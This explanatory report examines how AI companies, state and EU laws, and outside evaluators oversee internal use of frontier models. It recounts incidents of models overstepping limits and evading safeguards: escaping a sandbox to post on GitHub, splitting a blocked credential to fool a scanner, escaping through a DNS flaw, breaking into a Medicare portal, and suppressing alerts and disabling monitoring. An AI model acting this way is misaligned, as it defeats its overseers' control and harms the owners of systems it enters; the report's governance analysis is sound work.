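OpenAI had this problem with the long-running model mentioned above. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests had missed. In one exercise, the model's instructions were to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the exercise's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two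 disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

OpenAI withdrew staff access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The episode supports starting with a few users and close monitoring, and not relying too heavily on tests a company runs beforehand, however long they take.

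Anthropic also relies on written risk reports, such as its April update on Mythos Preview. Writing down why a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe forces a company's managers to find out whether the supporting facts are true. Technical staff received the unredacted text, so the people who work with the model every day could spot claims that did not match what they saw. But the public version came out weeks after staff had started using the model, too late to influence the decision to let them use it.

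Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. Anthropic can still choose to wait, and Business Today reported that it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. But employees who think the company should stop can no longer point to a promise that it will.

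### OpenAI's pauses and the rules that followed

OpenAI tightened its rules in several steps after the Hugging Face break-in. It first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. On August 7 it decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the lower "High" level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

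Later that month the company disclosed that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

Another pause began on September 20. OpenAI was training a research model in what it called an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web. The model got out through a mistake it found in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that monitoring software flagged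 the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

The first part of the upward route had therefore worked very quickly. OpenAI nevertheless stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because it could no longer be confident that its systems would contain them. It had teams of its own AI agents attack the research systems. The agents found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it, but found previously unknown software flaws and ways for agents to communicate secretly, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). Training resumed on October 1.

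During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power companies use them. The approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, since missing evidence is a reason to wait. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

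In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. Moving a model from research to staff use requires a safety review, as does moving it from staff use to release. The first move may be riskier. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. Once employees use a model for their work, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Much of the isolation is then gone, so the company relies more on monitoring and on the model behaving well. The same report describes a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

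Google DeepMind also uses safety cases, but they are triggered when a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company reviews a safety case before releasing such a model. In September 2025 it extended this to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research. The Future of Life Institute also credits it with adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework. This approach avoids spending effort on weak models, but it depends on somebody recognising that a model has reached the level. That became harder when Google DeepMind dropped the figure of "2x" from one of its thresholds. "Large-scale" is also ambiguous, and might not cover a project with 40 users.

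### What Stix and colleagues recommended

In 2025, before any of these incidents, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and test each model for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, before staff start using it. All three companies have moved in this direction. OpenAI's rule comes closest to the proposal because it applies whenever a model moves into staff use, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on a threshold and the best-known example at Anthropic is a single review.

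They also recommended two bodies that would deal only with internal deployment: a team to supervise it and a board to oversee the decisions. OpenAI spreads this work among its safety staff, the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that also has to consider releases. A dedicated team would have a practical advantage if it kept a list of every model in internal use, because it could notice when an executive's project was missing.

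The companies' practice differs most from the proposal in its timing. Stix and colleagues wanted developers to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview only when it announced the model. A card written before staff began using the model would have given the people approving internal use something specific to challenge.

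### Which rules a company can change alone

The companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic chose the length of its 24-hour review and could shorten it. Google DeepMind can move its thresholds. OpenAI could drop the review before staff use, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was already revising its safety rules in August. OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks of the break-in, faster than any legislature would have acted. But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly, and the evidence in the previous section suggests that it may not draw attention to the change.

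A company cannot remove the duty of oversight by editing a policy. OpenAI also cannot ignore its agreement with the two attorneys general about its safety committee, though the committee's power applies more clearly to releases than to internal use.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so it can change the text only within those laws. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The governance framework covers released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. An internal model that might help an employee design a weapon would seem to fall outside that wording, although the Preparedness Framework may still apply. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*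 reported that the company reviews the governance framework at least once a year, and that executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes.

### The invented project under OpenAI's rules

Suppose the invented company has adopted OpenAI's rules. The chief of disruption's project needs a safety review if it counts as internal deployment, which OpenAI describes as employees using a model "for practical work". But OpenAI's description of the research stage also covers using models in isolated environments. If the model works only in such an environment, the team could say in good faith that the project is still research. The team would then keep the stricter isolation but avoid the review. Under the definition of internal deployment used here, the project would need the review because the model's code is going into a real product.

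If the project does go to review, the team has to argue that the risk is acceptable. It might show that experts read every change the model makes to the code. Reviewers should then ask how good those experts are at finding deliberate flaws. OpenAI's governance framework lists the ability to insert subtle flaws "that survive expert review" as an example of the middle of its three tiers for loss of control. If the model has reached that tier, expert review is weaker evidence, and the team would need something else, such as a test in which other staff plant flaws and measure how many the experts catch.

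Suppose the reviewers approve the project, and a month later the model edits the software that monitors it. An alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a false alarm within half an hour. The chief of disruption has no special role here, but probably hears about the alert quickly because the project has stopped.

Safety staff then recommend keeping it stopped. The chief of disruption objects that the successor will be late and takes the matter to the chief executive. If the Safety Advisory Group considers the case, the company's leaders can still reject its advice. The board committee can step in if it knows about the disagreement. Under Delaware law, an officer who deliberately kept quiet about the edit would be taking a legal risk if they understood that it could seriously harm the company, but probably not if they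 honestly thought it was a harmless bug.

If the teams decide within the half hour that the alarm was false, work continues and the directors probably never hear about it. That is sensible for most alerts, since a board that read all of them would have no time to think about any. The board committee could check whether staff are dismissing real warnings by asking someone outside the project to re-examine a random sample of the alarms they called false.

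## What companies must tell governments

Government officials mostly have to rely on what the law requires a company to send them, whereas the company's directors can ask staff for a sample of dismissed alarms at any time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report to officials. These laws cover some work that companies keep from the public, but most of what officials receive is the companies' own descriptions of their work.

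### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model has been released. The total includes later rounds of training.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would not qualify. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

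Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
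- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they test for dangerous abilities, use outside assessors, protect the weights of unreleased models, and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

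A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not require a list of every change, so a company could probably still leave out some of the loosened commitments that Zhu found missing from changelogs.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model and its intended uses. Large developers must include a summary of the risk assessments. This duty begins when a company makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use does not need a report.

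The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how far people rely on its output. In the invented project, the company could argue that its use is extensive because the model's code shapes the next model, or that it is not because the 40 people involved might be a tiny share of its staff.

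Only one of the ten topics is limited to extensive internal use. The framework must still cover catastrophic risk from any internal use. A company could therefore skip the formal review for a small project, but it could not ignore the project's risks because of its size.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's records law. SB 53 does not specify how long a summary should be or what evidence must come with it, so a single page concluding that internal use poses no catastrophic risk might be enough. Charnock and colleagues wrote their list of proposed disclosures partly because neither SB 53 nor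 the EU's code specifies what companies should reveal about internal deployments.

Developers of any size have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The law recognises these kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
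- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (a test designed to provoke such behaviour does not count)

If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

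SB 53 also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The sentence "explores new products" on the invented company's website would almost certainly be lawful, because it is not about catastrophic risk. The company could be breaking the law if it announced that experts reviewed every change its models made to training code when it knew they did not.

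Only California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government body, so if a project's hidden customer is a defence agency, a sufficiently restrictive contract might keep some information from the state.

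### What New York changed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that its broad duties were not specific enough. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

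Much of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, follows California's SB 53 word for word, including the undefined term "extensively". But New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A court might read New York's wording as requiring more precision.

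The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires companies to report critical safety incidents much sooner, within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay its report by continuing to investigate what already looks like an incident. Companies must still submit the summaries of internal risk quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule, and officials may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows its officials to share incident reports but has no similar provision for the summaries.

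New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they must renew the registration every two years and provide their business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The state will publish the list of companies without the contact details. Companies do not have to list their models or executives, so the register would show that the invented company trains frontier models but would not include the chief of disruption or the project.

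A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) lets the office write rules and consider requiring more reports, so it could define "extensively" without waiting for the legislature. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although Davis Wright Tremaine says fines start at $1 million.

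### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some duties, including the audits, start a year later. The definitions mostly match California's, as does the rule on quarterly summaries, except that Illinois must agree to any other schedule. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

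The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* introduces a requirement that a large developer hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

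The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. An auditor who took this requirement seriously would ask whether the person in charge could stop a project, whatever their title.

The company has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor has no explicit duty to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

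### The EU and a company's own use

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which combine a model with the software and tools that make it usable. Companies that provide general-purpose models have duties when they place a model on the EU market, and further duties if the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties.

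Kwon and Casper explain how the Act may cover a model that its developer never releases, even though the model is not on the market in the ordinary sense. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so a company that connects a model to its code and tools and sets it to work has arguably put a system into service. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's main text, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market, and the duties for models would then apply.

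This argument is plausible but untested. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Whether the invented project is exempt could therefore depend on the company's plans for the successor. The company has a better case for exemption if it intends to keep the successor to itself than if it intends to sell it, because the training code would then look essential to a product.

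The Act also has two exemptions for research. One is for systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this would cover, for example, a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that speeds up commercial development. The other exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. The model writing the successor's code is already in service, even though the chief of disruption could truthfully say that the successor itself is still in development.

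Kwon and Casper's argument concerns systems that a company deploys in the EU, so the Act might not apply to the project if all 40 employees work in California.

If the Act applies, it is unclear how much regulators would learn. Companies that sign the code must give regulators a "high-level description" of how they manage risk, called a framework, and a much more detailed report on each model they place on the market. Kwon and Casper say that regulators would mainly see the framework for a purely internal model. This is hard to reconcile with their argument from Recital 97, because a model that counts as placed on the market would seem to need the detailed report too. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models, so it would probably reveal what the invented project does.

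### Three gaps, and how far they have narrowed

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its own law, Kwon and Casper compared the laws of California, New York and the EU with a proposed federal law and found three gaps.

One gap is unclear scope. It is uncertain what "extensively" means and where research ends and use begins. The gap has hardly narrowed, since Illinois copied "extensively" without defining it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but "extensively" is not among the terms it must review. New York's new office has the power to settle the question in that state.

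Companies also assess their systems at fixed moments, while internal systems change all the time. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, although no single change was large enough to require a disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's code handles this better in principle because it requires companies to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example after it gains access to new tools. But the company decides what is material. An annual audit in Illinois would also take place at a fixed moment, though the auditor could check whether the company had applied its own criteria honestly.

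The last gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. They cannot independently verify which internal systems exist, and they receive summaries without the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US regulators station inspectors at the plants. Illinois has narrowed this gap the most, because its auditors will be able to compare a company's public claims with its private records. Illinois will also require large developers to register, as New York does. But the audits are more than a year away, and an auditor can still miss a project that nobody mentions.

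### The invented project under each law

Suppose the chief of disruption's company counts as a large developer, its unreleased model is above the thresholds, and the team has members working in all four places. The table shows what the company would have to report about the project if nothing went wrong.

| Law | What the company reports | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
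| California, SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From 2027, every three months unless the office agrees otherwise | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Emergency Management Agency | From 2027, every three months unless the agency agrees otherwise | No |
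| Illinois, SB 315 | An audit report, which need not mention the project | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Yearly from 2028 | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general framework, and a detailed report if the model counts as placed on the market | European Commission's AI Office | When the model counts as placed on the market, with updates after material changes | Not in full |

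None of the state laws requires the company to name the project or the person running it. A summary might say that staff use AI models to write code, that experts check the results and that the company considers the risk low. Officials in all three states could read this summary without realising that a model was helping to build its successor.

Governments would not necessarily learn much more if something went wrong. In the earlier example, the model edits the software that monitors it. This is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived the company and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If safety staff dismiss the alert as a false alarm, nobody files a report. If they take ten days to conclude that the model was hiding its behaviour, the company then has 15 days to tell California. New York and Illinois could argue that the staff had good reason to believe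 this on the second day, so the report was due on the fifth.

The public would not see these incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside specialists from noticing that a report makes no sense.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked an OpenAI agent that was researching the country's public medical spending. The agent got around the block, opened non-public files and wrote to files on the system, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

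Mynavi News reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, while reviewing old evaluation work. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 but did not mention it. OpenAI notified the government on September 10 through a public mailbox for researchers reporting security flaws, so the news took even longer to reach ministers. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on September 23.

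The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed some of the delay was in Canberra.

OpenAI took 30 days to notify Australia after discovering the breach. If the breach had been a critical safety incident, SB 53 would have required a report by August 26. A 72-hour rule like those of New York and Illinois, which were not yet in force, would have required one by about August 14. But these reports would have gone to state officials in the US. None of the three laws requires a company to notify a foreign government or the owner of a system its model broke into.

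The breach was probably not a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured. A cyberattack without human oversight can create catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The agent got around the portal's controls, but there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI. On these facts, none of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. Altman's silence on September 1 would not have broken the rules on misleading statements either, since those rules cover what a company says.

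The EU's code comes closer to covering this breach. Kwon and Casper say it requires companies to report "serious cybersecurity breaches" even if they never release the model involved. It is debatable whether this one was serious enough, and the report would have gone to European regulators, not the Australian government.

A shorter deadline would therefore not have helped. To learn of such cases, a state would have to define an incident differently, for example as any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's system. That definition would also cover cases at other companies. According to Mynavi News, Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

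### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported Bonta's claim that the break-in at Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

California sued OpenAI under older laws rather than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The ban on "unlawful" practices can still let a state rely on breaches of other laws. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than the maximum under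 SB 53, but also for court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a judge agreed, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which may matter more to the company than a fine.

The complaint cites the Australian breach and says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The public learned that number because of a lawsuit. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, a much stronger tool than waiting for a quarterly summary. But an attorney general needs a reason to open an investigation, and in this case OpenAI had itself announced the Hugging Face break-in.

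OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is much closer to SB 53's definition of an incident than the Medicare breach was, but it would count only if the agents had deceived the company and catastrophic risk had materially increased. If OpenAI did file a report, the public could not read it.

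California does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53, and no state has yet published a summary of companies' filings. California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. The reports will contain anonymised totals, which may not reveal much when only a handful of companies are large enough to matter. California's report must cover incidents but not the summaries of internal risk, so the public may not learn how many of those summaries the state has received. New York and Illinois can include anything else their officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

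### Federal plans

The White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders have no official text showing what the White House asks of companies or whether the framework covers models that only staff use. California keeps companies' filings confidential, but the law specifying what they must file is public.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the laws in New York and California could be prime targets. In a separate policy document, the president calls on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development.

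Kwon and Casper examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and even model weights on request. This is far more than any state requires, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally could therefore ignore the law for years without penalty.

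By December 2026 members of Congress had made three more major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a purely internal project might never need it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear about the chief of disruption's project from the people working on it before the company had written a summary.

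## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Some AI companies already invite outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, to work inside the company with access to non-public systems and records, although no law yet requires it. The evaluators examine this evidence, reach a judgement, and publish as much as the company's terms allow.

When an outside evaluator examines a company's work, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator can find problems and is free to publish them. The evaluator has to see the relevant records and choose the questions, because truthful answers to easy questions can give false reassurance. It also matters who controls the conclusions, who pays, and whether the company can stop publication. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, treats choosing which risks to evaluate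 as part of independence. It also thinks the science is too immature for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best example of an evaluator examining several companies at once. It covers February 16 to March 16, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

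The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also answered a detailed questionnaire and shared information about how quickly AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and incidents companies had reported to it privately, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, under a separate arrangement made by an Anthropic employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within a day.

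METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular model at its release, so it could cover models that a company kept for itself. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

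The companies could, however, remove their non-public information or have METR make it anonymous. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a decision it acknowledged was subjective. It said the unmarked removals included a number of interesting supporting details but nothing important to those conclusions. Readers therefore know that METR found the full evidence convincing, but they can't judge that evidence for themselves.

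Any company could also have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, or why. METR did not assess the internal agents of developers that stayed out, such as xAI, and companies that volunteer may well be more careful than those that don't.

METR was unusually open about its dependence on good relations with the companies, which it said had affected its decision to allow silent exits and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is ordinary editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That was probably a greater loss for readers, since a regulator with limited staff would like to know which company has the weakest monitoring.

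These terms did not become standard. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement before the model's release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post, as METR (2026) explained at the top.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement between President Trump and leading AI executives. The accord includes independent evaluation but no explanation of how to carry it out.

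In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13. As recently as October 5, they said, the companies wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rival companies. One of the people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

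Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

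Both replies are more consistent with the anonymous sources than they seem. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the full text, but a company can change a report substantially by removing parts of it. The talks were moving quickly, so the sources' account is better evidence of what the companies first asked for than of what they eventually agreed to.

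Reuters also saw a contract of a kind AI companies already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Many businesses use similar clauses with suppliers. But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so the clause can let the company block the whole report.

For the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers investigated seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

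OpenAI redacted the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

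Readers can allow for redactions more easily than for changes of emphasis. If the evaluator marks the gap, they can see that a paragraph is missing, but they can't see that an awkward finding used to be on the first page. The missing transcripts could have done more damage than either, because the evaluators might have reached the wrong conclusion without knowing it.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic chose a commercial company as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

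The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, under which it brings Claude to its clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Accenture's revenue was $18.7 billion in a single quarter, so it hardly depends on the evaluation fees. It may have more to lose from a finding that makes its clients nervous about using Claude. Readers should know about this conflict of interest, though it doesn't necessarily mean that Faculty will soften its findings.

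METR received stronger terms on October 15, two days after the Reuters report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

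UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was also encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, though those in the middle tier receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

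Starting new evaluators on restricted terms makes sense, since a careless one could leak information that helps someone make a weapon. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get better access, so an evaluator that hopes for it has a reason to be agreeable in its first report, which also needs Anthropic's approval.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation when the dispute became public. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could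 redact. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal any redactions on their own authority.

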